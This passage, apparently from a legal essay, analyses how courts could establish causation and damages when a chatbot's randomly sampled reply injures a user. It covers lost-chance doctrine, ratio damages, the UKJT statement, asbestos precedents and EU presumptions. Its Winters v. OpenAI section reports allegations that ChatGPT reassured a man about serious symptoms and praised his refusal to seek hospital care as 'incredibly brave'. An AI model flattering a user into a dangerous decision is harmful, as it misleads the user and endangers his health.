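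The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to allow damages for lost chances in medical cases. *Hotson* (1987) concerned a boy who injured his hip in a fall and did not get prompt treatment. According to *English law for the surgeon III*, there was a 75% chance that part of the bone would have died even if the hospital had treated him the same day. The boy had won 25% of full damages, but the House of Lords overturned the award.

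The question came up again in the House of Lords in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). A doctor had carelessly told Mr Gregg that a cancerous lump under his arm was harmless. E-lawresources' *Gregg v Scott* reports that the resulting nine-month delay reduced his chance of disease-free survival from 42% to 25%. Mr Gregg lost by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls wrote in dissent, in a passage quoted in Oxford University Press's *Chapter 9 Pointers*, that losing a 45% prospect of recovery is just as real a loss as losing a 55% prospect.

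California, where a San Francisco court is hearing many of the suits over ChatGPT together, also rejects the doctrine. The leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). A radiologist noticed something of "unknown significance" on Kenneth Dumas's chest X-ray and recommended another look in three months, but Dumas said that his doctors never told him. He turned out to have lung cancer. A jury awarded him $321,400 after the judge instructed it on lost chance, but the doctors won their appeal. According to LexPlug's *Dumas v. Cooney*, a patient must show that the negligence more likely than not caused the injury, and cannot recover for a mere chance of a better outcome. A year later, in *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), the Court of Appeal applied the same rule to wrongful-death claims for patients whose chance of survival was already below 50%.

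### Whether a random draw is a chance the law can recognise

One reason for the refusal in *Gregg* bears directly on language models. According to the law firm CMS's summary, Lord Hoffmann held that the law treats every event as having a definite cause, whether or not anyone can discover it. On this view, prompt treatment either would have cured Mr Gregg or would not have. The 42% chance described only people's uncertainty about which, so it was not something a doctor could take away from him. The law already deals with such uncertainty through the burden of proof.

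*Hotson* fits this account well. By the time the boy reached the hospital, the fall had either left enough blood vessels intact to save the bone or it had not. Nobody could tell which, but it was settled before the hospital did anything wrong.

In *Losses of Chances in the Law* (1996), the legal scholar Helen Reece had instead argued that the law should compensate for a lost chance when the outcome was undetermined. No evidence could ever reveal what would have happened in such a case, so the chance itself is something real that the claimant can lose. On her view, the ordinary standard of proof is appropriate when the past had already settled the outcome, as in *Hotson*, because the probability then reflects only ignorance of the facts.

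Stevens (2005) notes that Lord Hoffmann, in *Gregg v Scott*, allowed an exception for chances that depend on a human decision rather than on physical facts, and objects that a state of mind is a fact too. An English court had awarded damages for the loss of such a chance in *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), where the organiser of a beauty contest failed to tell a semi-finalist about the final selection in time for her to attend. The exception doesn't cover a chatbot's reply, because no person decides what the sampler draws.

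There is a good argument that a sampler's output is determined, because the fixed model would give one definite reply if replayed with the same draws. The case is then like *Hotson*, with the generator's state in place of the blood vessels. Lord Hoffmann's assumption is debatable for cancer but almost literally true of a pseudo-random generator. The 33% in the common version measures our ignorance, which a complete log could remove.

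The opposing argument depends on when the developer was careless. The boy's blood vessels were already intact or torn when the hospital made its mistake. A developer, however, may release a model without a safeguard months before an injury, when no generator has yet produced the random numbers used for this user's reply. Those numbers may depend on when the user presses a key and on who else is using the service. At the time of the breach, the outcome was therefore not yet settled, and the bad reply had a 60% chance of occurring, which the safeguard would have reduced to 40%.

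Lord Hoffmann could answer that keypresses have causes too, but determinism settles only what the deployed model did. The fixed model's reply also depends on what the court chooses to leave unchanged. If the service recorded the generator's state and the court holds the draws constant, there seems little reason to speak of a lost chance. If the court thinks the fixed model would have received fresh draws, the outcome is undetermined for the court's purposes, even though a computer calculated every number.

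Reece's line would also have an odd consequence for developers. A company could replace its random number generator with a chip that measures quantum noise, which physicists usually regard as truly random. Users would notice no difference and the failure rates would stay the same, but users could now claim compensation for a lost chance.

### Subtraction and ratio on 1,000 users

Courts that award damages for lost chances must also decide how much to award. Almost all of them subtract the original risk from the increased risk. In *Herskovits*, the risk of death rose from 61% to 75%, so this method gives the family 14% of full damages. The law professors Robert Rhee and Kenneth Simons prefer to divide the increase by the total risk, which gives 14/75, or 19%. Because the patient died, a few people have suggested subtracting the original risk from 100%, which gives 39%.

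With p1 for the deployed model's rate of harm and p0 for the fixed model's, the three shares are:

subtraction = p1 − p0

ratio = (p1 − p0) / p1

subtraction from 100% = 1 − p0

The ratio equals the lower bound on the probability of necessity, so under monotonicity it is exactly the probability that the missing safeguard caused the injury. The table shows the result of applying each method to everyone injured in 1,000 conversations. Totals are in full awards, so a total of 200 would fully compensate 200 people.

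| Rule | Common: each of 600 gets | Common: total | Rare: each of 40 gets | Rare: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, assuming monotonicity | 0% | 0 | 100% | 40 |
| Subtraction | 20% | 120 | 3% | 1.2 |
| Ratio | 33% | 200 | 75% | 30 |
| Subtraction from 100% | 60% | 360 | 99% | 39.6 |

Under monotonicity, the missing safeguard caused 200 injuries in the common version and 30 in the rare one, and only the ratio method pays for exactly that many. (Today's courts would not use partial damages in the rare version at all, because the claimants there can meet the ordinary standard.)

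Subtraction pays too little because every user loses some chance of avoiding injury, but only the injured are compensated. In the common version, each of the 1,000 users lost 20 percentage points of that chance, which adds up to 200 injuries. The 600 injured users receive compensation equivalent to 120 injuries. The other 80 correspond to the losses of the 400 unharmed users, who receive nothing. The shortfall grows as the harm becomes rarer. In *Herskovits*, where the risk was 75%, subtraction gives the family a quarter less than the ratio method. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 200, subtraction gives an injured user 99.5% less.

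Subtraction from 100% has the opposite fault. It gives the probability of necessity for independent draws, which explains the figures of 360 and 39.6. But the claimant would still receive 40% of the damages if the safeguard did nothing and both models failed 60% of the time.

The ratio method depends less on monotonicity than it seems to. In the common version, the fix reduces injuries by 200 overall under any coupling, and under the ratio method the developer pays for exactly that net difference, which is the right total for deterrence. A safeguard that costs as much as 150 injuries is worth having if it prevents 200, but a developer who expects to pay only 120 awards would save money by leaving it out. The ratio is less satisfactory for compensation, because with independent draws each claimant has a 60% probability of necessity but receives 33% of the damages.

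Even when the total is right, much of the money goes to the wrong people. Under monotonicity, the 200 users whom the fix would have spared receive only a third of their loss, and the other 400 also receive a third, though they are owed nothing. A replay could separate the two groups so that the 200 receive full compensation. Under the ordinary rule, a developer in the common version has a reason not to keep the records needed for a replay, since without them it pays nothing. The ratio method removes that reason, because the developer pays for 200 injuries with or without the records.

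Pressman observes that the formula depends on the theory behind the doctrine. If the injury is the lost chance itself, subtraction measures its size. If the injury is the death and the court has only relaxed the standard of proof, the ratio measures the probability that the defendant caused it. A 2024 draft of the Restatement's part on remedies adopts subtraction because it matches how courts have understood the injury.

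If a court regards the sampler's output as determined, no user lost a chance, and only relaxed proof with the ratio method makes sense. If the output is undetermined, all 1,000 users lost a chance, and it is hard to explain why the unharmed ones get no compensation.

### Pressman's proposal for all of tort law

Pressman would keep the ratio method and apply it everywhere. One of his two reforms, Expansion, would award partial damages outside medicine, for example in suits over drugs and other products. The other, Symmetry, would also award partial damages to claimants who can meet the ordinary standard and now recover in full. If negligence raises a risk from 2% to 10% and the harm is worth $200, the claimant would receive $160. Several of the cases he discusses would come out differently:

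| Case | Change in risk | Court awarded | Ratio method for all torts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Herskovits*, late cancer diagnosis | 61% to 75% | Part | 19% |
| *McBride*, heart patient not treated in hospital | 15% to 30–35% | All | 50–57% |
| *Marder*, contraceptive device | 3% to 3.9–5.7% | Nothing | 23–47% |
| *Manko*, swine flu vaccine | 3.4 times as high | All | 71% |

Pressman calls these "chance of caused loss" cases rather than "caused loss of chance" cases. The court compensates for the physical injury and discounts the award for its uncertainty about the cause. This avoids the dispute between Hoffmann and Reece, because a court can be uncertain about an outcome whether it was determined or random.

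Pressman's rule also answers the objection that paying for chances makes people liable for mere risk. Simons warns that if a lost chance is an injury, everyone a speeding driver endangers could claim, including those the car missed. Pressman agrees this would be a bad system. Two people who ran the same risk would receive the same small sum, although only one was hurt, and most people would never learn that they had been at risk. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could create an enormous number of claimants. In the rare version, the 960 users in every thousand who got good advice would still have a claim if risk alone were enough, whereas Pressman's rule would let only the 40 injured users sue.

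Symmetry is harder to accept, because it takes money from people with strong cases. In the rare version, each award would fall from 100% to 75%. The fix would have prevented injury to 30 of the 40 claimants, and each of those 30 would lose a quarter of their compensation to offset payments to the other ten, whom nobody can identify. Pressman replies that paying partial damages in weak cases and full damages in strong ones charges defendants too much. A developer with one product like the common version and another like the rare one would pay 200 plus 40 awards for 230 injuries. Economists worry that such overpayment leads to excessive caution, but the effect may be small here because a court should not find a developer negligent for omitting a safeguard that costs more than the harm it would prevent.

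Pressman concedes that the ordinary rule's errors could cancel out for a defendant facing a wide mixture of cases, who would lose some it should have won and win some it should have lost. This is much less likely for an AI developer, because thousands of claims about one missing safeguard may all involve the same two failure rates, and the errors would then all favor the same side. In the common version, the developer never pays, however many people sue.

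Courts have mostly confined the doctrine to medicine because they fear that it would otherwise replace the ordinary standard of proof. Nebraska's highest court gave this as a reason for rejecting the doctrine. The law professor Mark Geistfeld has proposed a principled limit. He argues that if doctors could always escape liability by pointing to the patient's illness, their duty to very sick patients would mean nothing, so courts should ignore the illness when they decide liability and consider it only when they calculate damages. Pressman replies that many other fields have similar groups of claimants. The 600 users in the common version are such a group, because a duty to remove a third of a chatbot's failures means little if nobody can sue for its breach.

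Pressman sees no good reason to limit damages for lost chances to medicine, so he would not limit them. But he does not want every award to depend on a calculation. Courts could still use burdens of proof and presumptions to treat some probabilities as zero or one. Jurors who are 80% sure that speeding caused a crash now award full damages, and his approach leaves it unclear when they should stop doing so.

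Damages could also be higher for a chatbot than in a medical case, because the fixed model's 40% failure rate comes from the developer's own product, while the risk that remains after good medical care comes from the disease. Pressman mentions a proposal by Steven Shavell, an economist of law, that a negligent person should pay for all the harm their act causes, even harm that a careful version of the act would also have caused. Under that rule, the developer in the common version would pay for all 600 injuries. Pressman would deduct the 400 injuries that careful conduct would also have caused, leaving 200.

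### *Winters v. OpenAI*

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over medical advice from ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations. Winters had been asking GPT-4o about his health for months when he had a dizzy spell on 4 June 2025 and a worse one four days later while preaching. Emergency staff examined him and told him his condition appeared stable.

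Over the next weeks, ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in his recliner. One reply suggested that his condition would not be serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July, blood clots in both lungs caused a massive pulmonary embolism that nearly killed him. Hours before, he had mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT had replied that it was very likely not dangerous. OpenAI says its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, as CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

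The complaint gives two accounts of the cause. The first is that the advice to rest kept Winters immobile, which produced the clots. His doctors concluded that the embolism had developed from a lack of movement. The second is that the advice delayed his treatment. The doctors also thought that a series of smaller embolisms might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, some clots may have formed before he began resting in the recliner. That would weaken the first account but strengthen the second, because an earlier examination might have found them.

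OpenAI can use the complaint's own facts against both accounts. Winters was so dizzy that he could hardly cross a room, and he might have stayed in the recliner even without any advice. Emergency staff had seen him on 8 June and not sent him for treatment, so a doctor a week later might have missed the clots as well.

Loss of chance seems well suited to the claim about delay, which combines several uncertainties. Suppose jurors think there is an 80% chance that the fixed model would have told Winters to see a doctor, an 80% chance that he would then have gone, and a 70% chance that the doctor would have found the clots in time. These figures are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps happened. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is about 45%. Under the ordinary rule, Winters would receive nothing for the delay. A court that relaxed the standard of proof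 could award him 45% of his damages.

Winters is unlikely to find a court that would compensate him for a lost chance. California rejects the doctrine, and neither Florida, where he lives, nor North Carolina, where he last worked as a pastor, is on Pressman's list of states that accept it. Even a state that accepts it for medical malpractice might not apply it to a software company, although his claim that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence could help him. His complaint instead asks for full damages and, in the usual California wording, calls the chatbot's defects a "substantial factor" in his injury.

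The length of the conversation may help him with the first step, because he received several hundred messages of medical advice. If a fixed model told him to see a doctor in only 5% of its replies, and the replies were independent, he would have a 99.4% chance of receiving that advice at least once in 100 replies. But replies in one conversation are unlikely to be independent, and he had already resisted his congregation, so he might have ignored a single warning among many reassurances.

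Tests of newer models could also be used to estimate the fixed model's failure rate. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a later OpenAI product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of genuine emergencies. If the fixed model failed at that rate, Winters could not satisfy the doubling rule even if GPT-4o failed every time, and the ratio method would give him at most 48% of his damages. The ordinary rule would then protect OpenAI because its newer product also underestimated the urgency of most emergencies in the test.

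Winters's lawyers can avoid this comparison by arguing for a stricter fixed model. The complaint says that a careful company would have built "hard stops" into conversations about medical care. A model that reliably stops would almost never give the bad reply, so the sampler would hardly matter. The main uncertainties would then be whether Winters would have gone to a doctor and what the doctor would have found.

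## Rules of proof: the view that existing law can cope with the uncertainty

Courts often have to decide whether someone like Winters would have gone to a doctor, and what the doctor would have found. People are at least as unpredictable as language models, and no court has a record of the chance events in a person's brain. Many lawyers therefore think a model's randomness requires no new theory of causation. In their view, a court needs the best available evidence and a rule about who loses when that evidence doesn't settle the question, and existing law provides both.

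### Judging what people would have done

In *McWilliams v. Sir William Arrol* (1962), the House of Lords had to decide whether a steel erector who fell to his death from a tower in a Scottish shipyard would have worn a safety belt if one had been available. His employer should have provided belts but had moved them to another site a few days earlier. McWilliams's widow lost because witnesses said he hardly ever wore one. He might have worn one that day, but the judges asked only what he would probably have done, not whether there was a definite fact about it.

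In *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a small boy with breathing difficulties. The boy suffered brain damage, which a tube in his airway would have prevented. The doctor testified that she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The House of Lords accepted this, then asked whether every competent doctor would have inserted the tube. It decided that some would not have, and the family lost.

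A case about a chatbot is arguably easier, because an engineer can rerun the conversation, whereas nobody could rerun the events of McWilliams's last morning. If judges can decide a widow's claim on evidence of her husband's habits, they can surely decide a user's claim on better evidence about a model.

The comparison is weaker when the evidence is inconclusive. McWilliams's habits left little doubt that he would not have worn a safety belt, whereas in the common version of the example the rates show only that the probability of necessity is between 33% and 100%. The claimant then loses because they bear the burden of proof, and the court never has to say what it means to claim that a random model "would have" replied differently.

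That is an advantage, but it leaves every injured user in the common version without compensation. To avoid this, the law needs rules that sometimes move the burden of proof or change what the claimant has to prove, and English and American courts have developed several.

### The Legal Statement of July 2026

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a government-backed group of lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology. In July 2026 it published a Legal Statement on liability for AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. The barrister Matthew Lavy led the drafting. The statement does not bind courts, but Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

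The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) found no conceptual reason why the law of negligence could not apply to AI failures, although no court seems to have applied it to one yet. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce considers the but-for test generally flexible enough for such cases. The taskforce accepted that the workings of AI can make causation hard to prove, but it called these difficulties "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields, in a passage quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

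A developer also would not usually escape liability by saying that the model acted on its own. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the taskforce compared AI to a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the chain of causation. Freshfields quotes the taskforce's conclusion that liability for a system's autonomous acts is "highly likely" unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A developer whose own tests show dangerous advice in 4% of conversations can hardly call such advice unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which user would receive it.

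The taskforce distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about factual causation, and different legal rules apply to each. In the first, evidence is missing because somebody destroyed it, tampered with it or never collected it. In the second, the AI's opacity may make it scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened.

Whether a record could show what a corrected chatbot model would have replied depends on how the court treats the model's random draws. If the court holds the draws constant, the random number generator's state would show the reply, so a service that did not record that state has left a gap in the evidence. If the court assumes that the corrected model would have received fresh draws, no record could have shown its reply.

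### Experiments, and records the defendant should have kept

An expert may be able to fill a gap in the evidence by experiment. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes experts reviewing the prompts and testing different scenarios. The interventional reading relies on these comparisons of failure rates. They would be enough by themselves in the rare version of the example, because they put the probability of necessity at 75% or more, but the claimant needs further help in the common version.

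That help might come from *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a claim for hearing loss from work on the company's ships. The company should have measured the noise but never did, so nobody could prove how loud it had been. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, the judge should treat the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. According to Mandagere, the taskforce thinks this could help someone harmed by AI if the application's developer should have recorded certain inputs but did not.

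A user would first have to show that the developer ought to have recorded the generator's state. Many services do not keep it, and the developer would say that no reasonable company does. The user could answer that Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging what a later replay needs, and that the state takes up very little space. But a court might hesitate to make recording it part of a developer's duty of care, because the record protects nobody until there is a lawsuit, whereas measuring noise protects workers' hearing.

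A court also needs some evidence from the claimant before it can read that evidence benevolently. A sailor can testify that he had to shout to be heard, but a user knows nothing about the random draws. A court could still use the principle to settle a disputed assumption. In the common version, the probability of necessity is 33% if the two models' outcomes move together and 60% if their draws are independent. A judge who blamed the developer for the missing record could refuse to assume that the outcomes move together and accept the 60% figure.

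California has gone further in a similar situation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his five-year-old son drowned in a motel pool. The law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign warning that there was none, and it had done neither. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court observed that a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the motel's violation had deprived the family of evidence. The court therefore shifted the burden of proof to the motel, which had to show that its violation had not caused the deaths.

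The missing emergency detector in the health app fits this reasoning if it would have logged what it flagged, because leaving it out removed both a protection and a record. Further training on medical emergencies fits less well, because it would have made the model safer without leaving any additional evidence of what happened in a conversation.

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer, which has better access to the evidence, would change the result in the common version but not the technical dispute. The developer would have to show that the injury would probably have happened anyway, meaning that the probability of necessity is below 50%. It could not show this from the rates either, so it would lose. It could still win by proving monotonicity, which brings the figure down to 33%, or by producing a log and a replay in which the fixed model gives the same bad reply.

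### When no evidence could settle the matter

In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had each negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Doctors could not tell whose asbestos had caused it, so each employer could say that it was probably someone else's. The House of Lords held that the workers needed to show only that an employer's breach had materially increased their risk. Mandagere quotes the taskforce's view that the impossibility of showing what an AI system would otherwise have done "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way".

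A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, although some lawyers argue that they should. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because an AI system underestimates Christmas demand. The retailer could not count on *Fairchild*, whereas a user injured by bad medical advice would at least have a personal injury claim.

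The user would still have to show that proof was impossible. If a replay can show whether the missing safeguard caused the injury, the court has no reason to relax the test. *Fairchild* becomes relevant if the court decides that the fixed model would have received fresh draws. The missing safeguard raised the risk of injury by half, from 40% to 60%. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court accepted a much smaller increase. Asbestos exposure at a factory had raised an office worker's risk of mesothelioma by 18% above the background risk from asbestos in the general air.

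*Sienkiewicz* also helps a user because it had only one negligent defendant. The other possible source of the disease did not involve negligence, and neither would the failures that a fixed model would still produce.

The main authority on the other side is *Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). A hospital gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and he went blind, but four other conditions common in premature babies could also have blinded him. The House of Lords held that he could not win merely by showing that the oxygen had added to his risk. Judges have since distinguished *Wilsher* from the asbestos cases because the possible causes of the blindness worked in different ways. A chatbot case is closer to the asbestos cases on this point, because the injury comes from the same bad advice whether or not a safeguard would have stopped it.

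A bigger obstacle is that judges regard *Fairchild* as a narrow exception. Claimants could make the same argument about any machine with a failure rate, and a court that accepted it for chatbots would find it hard to reject it for other machines.

If a court did accept it, the damages might be only partial. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that an employer liable under *Fairchild* should pay in proportion to its share of the risk. Parliament quickly restored full liability, but only for mesothelioma. Under *Barker*, the developer in the common version would pay for 20 of the 60 percentage points of risk, or 33% of the damages. Pressman's ratio method gives the same award. English courts could thus award damages for a chatbot's added risk, even though the House of Lords refused to award them for lost chances in *Gregg v. Scott*.

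California's Supreme Court relaxed the causation test for asbestos cases in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997). A claimant must show that exposure to a company's product was a substantial factor in contributing to the total dose, and so to the risk of cancer, but need not trace the cancer to that company's fibres. The court declined to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturers. A chatbot user in California could argue that a missing safeguard similarly contributed to the risk of harm. But the court wrote the rule for asbestos-related cancer, and California's refusal to compensate patients for lost chances suggests that its judges would be reluctant to extend it.

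### Several companies at fault

The final version of the Legal Statement added a discussion of material contribution to damage. Mandagere describes this doctrine as applying when several wrongdoers together caused a harm but none of them alone was a but-for cause. The taskforce saw no reason in principle why the doctrine could not apply to AI.

*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) recounts an example of two waste plants, one run by human staff and the other by an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. Whether the doctrine is needed depends on the amounts. If the threshold is 10 units and each plant discharges 6, each is an ordinary but-for cause, because the river would have stayed below 10 without it. If each discharges 12, neither is a but-for cause, because the other's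 waste would have been enough. If three plants discharge 6 units each, none is necessary or sufficient, and all three would escape liability under the but-for test.

The doctrine would solve the problem of the health app with two missing safeguards, because the injury would not have happened if both companies had taken care. It would not help when one developer's chatbot gives one bad reply, because the only other contributor is the sampler, which is not a wrongdoer.

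Damage that builds up gradually may be different. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), dust from two kinds of machine damaged a steelworker's lungs, and his employer was at fault for the dust from only one kind. The House of Lords held the employer liable without requiring a second wrongdoer, because that dust had made a material contribution to the disease.

A long conversation can resemble that factory. Over 2,000 replies, a model that gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of them does so about ten times, and a fixed model with a rate of 0.1% does so about twice. If a single dangerous reply is enough to cause the injury, the fix would have prevented only about 14% of the injuries, as calculated earlier. But if every such reply makes the user's condition a little worse, a court could compare the roughly eight extra replies due to the missing safeguard to the guilty dust. The claimant would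 need medical evidence that the harm accumulated.

American courts have a different rule for cases in which only one of several wrongdoers did the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who was hit in the eye by a pellet and could not tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and since neither could, both were liable. A similar case could arise if a user consulted two negligently built chatbots, deleted the conversations, and could not remember which one had advised staying at home. *Summers* does not cover the ordinary chatbot claim, in which the cause of the harm was either the developer's carelessness or bad luck.

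### European presumptions

The European Union has put comparable rules into legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and counts medically recognised psychological harm as personal injury. It covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not apply to the models in the first chatbot suits. Northern Ireland will adopt it too, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

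The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive can help the claimant get evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

The directive also contains presumptions, which courts must apply when certain conditions hold:

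| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage |
| The defect caused the damage | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect |
| Either or both | Even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely |

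The presumption about typical damage could greatly help the chatbot's user. If a court finds the model defective because it tells people with dangerous symptoms to wait, an injury from delayed treatment is the kind of damage one would expect from that defect. The court would then presume the causal link, and the user would not have to prove what the fixed model would have replied.

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, much as it could under *Haft*. In the rare version, the developer cannot rely on the failure rates, because they show that the missing safeguard caused at least 75% of the injuries. It would need specific evidence, such as a replay in which the fixed model repeats the bad advice. In the common version, the rates do not settle whether the missing safeguard caused the injury, so the presumption stands unless the developer can also show that the two models tend to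 fail in the same cases.

The presumption for complex cases is less certain because the directive does not give a percentage for "likely". If it means more than 50%, a lower bound of 33% does not satisfy it. If a smaller probability is enough, many claimants with the common version's figures could use the presumption.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. Under its main provision, courts would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, which is the link that a model's randomness affects. The claimant would have had to show that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage. For systems outside the EU's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the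 court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claims based on a developer's carelessness therefore still depend on each country's own rules of proof.

England may move closer to the Product Liability Directive. English law currently imposes liability without fault only for physical products, so it would not cover most chatbots. In October 2026 the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposed extending this liability to software and AI systems. It also proposed a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027.

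### The same figures under different rules

A claimant's success can depend entirely on which of these rules applies:

| Rule | Common, with failure rates alone | Common, if outcomes move together | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove but-for causation | Developer wins | Developer wins | Claimant wins |
| Developer must disprove it (*Haft*, EU presumptions) | Claimant wins | Developer wins | Claimant wins |
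| Claimant must prove a material increase in risk (*Fairchild*) | Claimant wins | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |

The rare version has the same outcome in every row, so a court could decide it without choosing among the rules. In the common version, the rules of proof do produce a verdict, as their defenders say, but different rules produce opposite verdicts on the same evidence. The choice between them depends on whose fault the uncertainty is and who should bear its consequences. A judge can decide that without a theory of what a random model would have done. However, a judge who applies *Fairchild* does need to know whether the missing answer was lost or never existed, which raises the question about the draws again.

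### Lawyers who see a gap

Bathaee does not share the taskforce's confidence. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* argues that American law is built on doctrines about human conduct, and that intent and causation are the two most likely to fail when courts apply them to AI. The paper attributes this to the nature of machine-learning algorithms, which learn from enormous amounts of data.

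The objection that AI models are opaque is stronger for intent than for factual causation. A court that wants to know why a system did something may have to look inside it. An engineer can measure how often a safeguard prevents a bad reply just by running the model with and without it and counting the bad replies. The pharmaceutical cases on relative risk also relied on figures for how many people became ill, rather than on an account of how the drug worked. Opacity matters more when nobody can run the test.

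The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the taskforce's draft, makes a more practical objection. The draft had said that courts "may well" approach causation differently when evidence is hard to obtain, but that this remained to be seen. English claimants' lawyers often risk their own fees on a case. The association replied that such a case would be a very large risk for a law firm, so injured people would struggle to find a lawyer. It also pointed out that someone whose smart fridge catches fire has the fridge but probably no access to its software, especially before the case begins.

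Lavy said at the launch that the causation gap was more theoretical than real, since courts had found ways to deal with mesothelioma, but he conceded that certainty might have to wait for decided cases. These positions are compatible. The mesothelioma claimants had to appeal to the House of Lords to get a fair result, and a flexible rule may well produce a fair result in the Supreme Court yet still be useless to an injured person whose lawyer cannot predict it.

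The difficulties may grow as AI systems take on longer tasks with less supervision. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce concedes that at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it hard to hold providers liable unless tort law develops further. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was more critical in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). It called the law as a whole "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI would be unable to get redress. It also found that developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. A change in the burden of proof would not help a claimant whose only available defendant is a small company without access to the model.

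### What a later test needs

All these rules work better when the parties can test the model, so much depends on what the developer keeps.

| Record | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The deployed model's weights (the learned numbers that make up its neural network) | Nobody can measure its failure rate or replay the conversation |
| The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and any documents or search results the model received | The test measures a different product |
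| The full chat log, including memories carried over from earlier chats | The expert has to guess what the user asked and what the model knew |
| The sampler's code and settings, such as temperature | The rates may be wrong, and nobody can choose between the competing couplings |
| The seed or the generator's state | An expert can estimate the outcome but not replay it |

For an exact replay, the expert also needs the serving software and the batch records, because of the rounding errors described earlier. Lack of storage space is a weak excuse for losing the weights, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

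American courts expect parties to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and can penalise those who destroy it. That duty protects the weights and the system prompt, which still exist when the claimant's lawyer first writes to the company. It usually arises too late to preserve the generator's state, which the service overwrites as soon as it has picked the next token. The EU's disclosure rule has the same limit, because a company can disclose only what it has. If courts or legislators want replays to be possible, they will have to require services to record the generator's state before anyone is hurt.

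A claimant can endanger the evidence too. Among other remedies, Winters asks the court to order the destruction of GPT-4o, the model that advised him. If OpenAI destroyed every copy, no expert could measure how often the model gave such advice or test whether a safeguard would have changed its replies. Winters would presumably have his verdict by then, but an appeal court might order a new trial, and other people who blame the model for their injuries would lose their best evidence. The court could instead order OpenAI to take the model out of use and deposit a sealed copy, with its system prompts and sampler settings, until those cases are over.

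## What counts as the fixed model

An expert with a sealed copy of the deployed model can repeat what the service did. But a claim about causation also involves a second model, which usually never existed, and the parties can describe it very differently. A developer may say that reasonable care required only a modest filter, while the injured user may say that it required different training or not selling the chatbot at all. The two sides can agree on every record and measurement and still disagree about causation, because they are comparing the deployed model with different alternatives.

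### Five fixes for one injury

In the common version of the example, the deployed model tells 60% of users with the dangerous symptom to wait. Five fixes could each count as correcting this, but they differ in how much they leave to chance.

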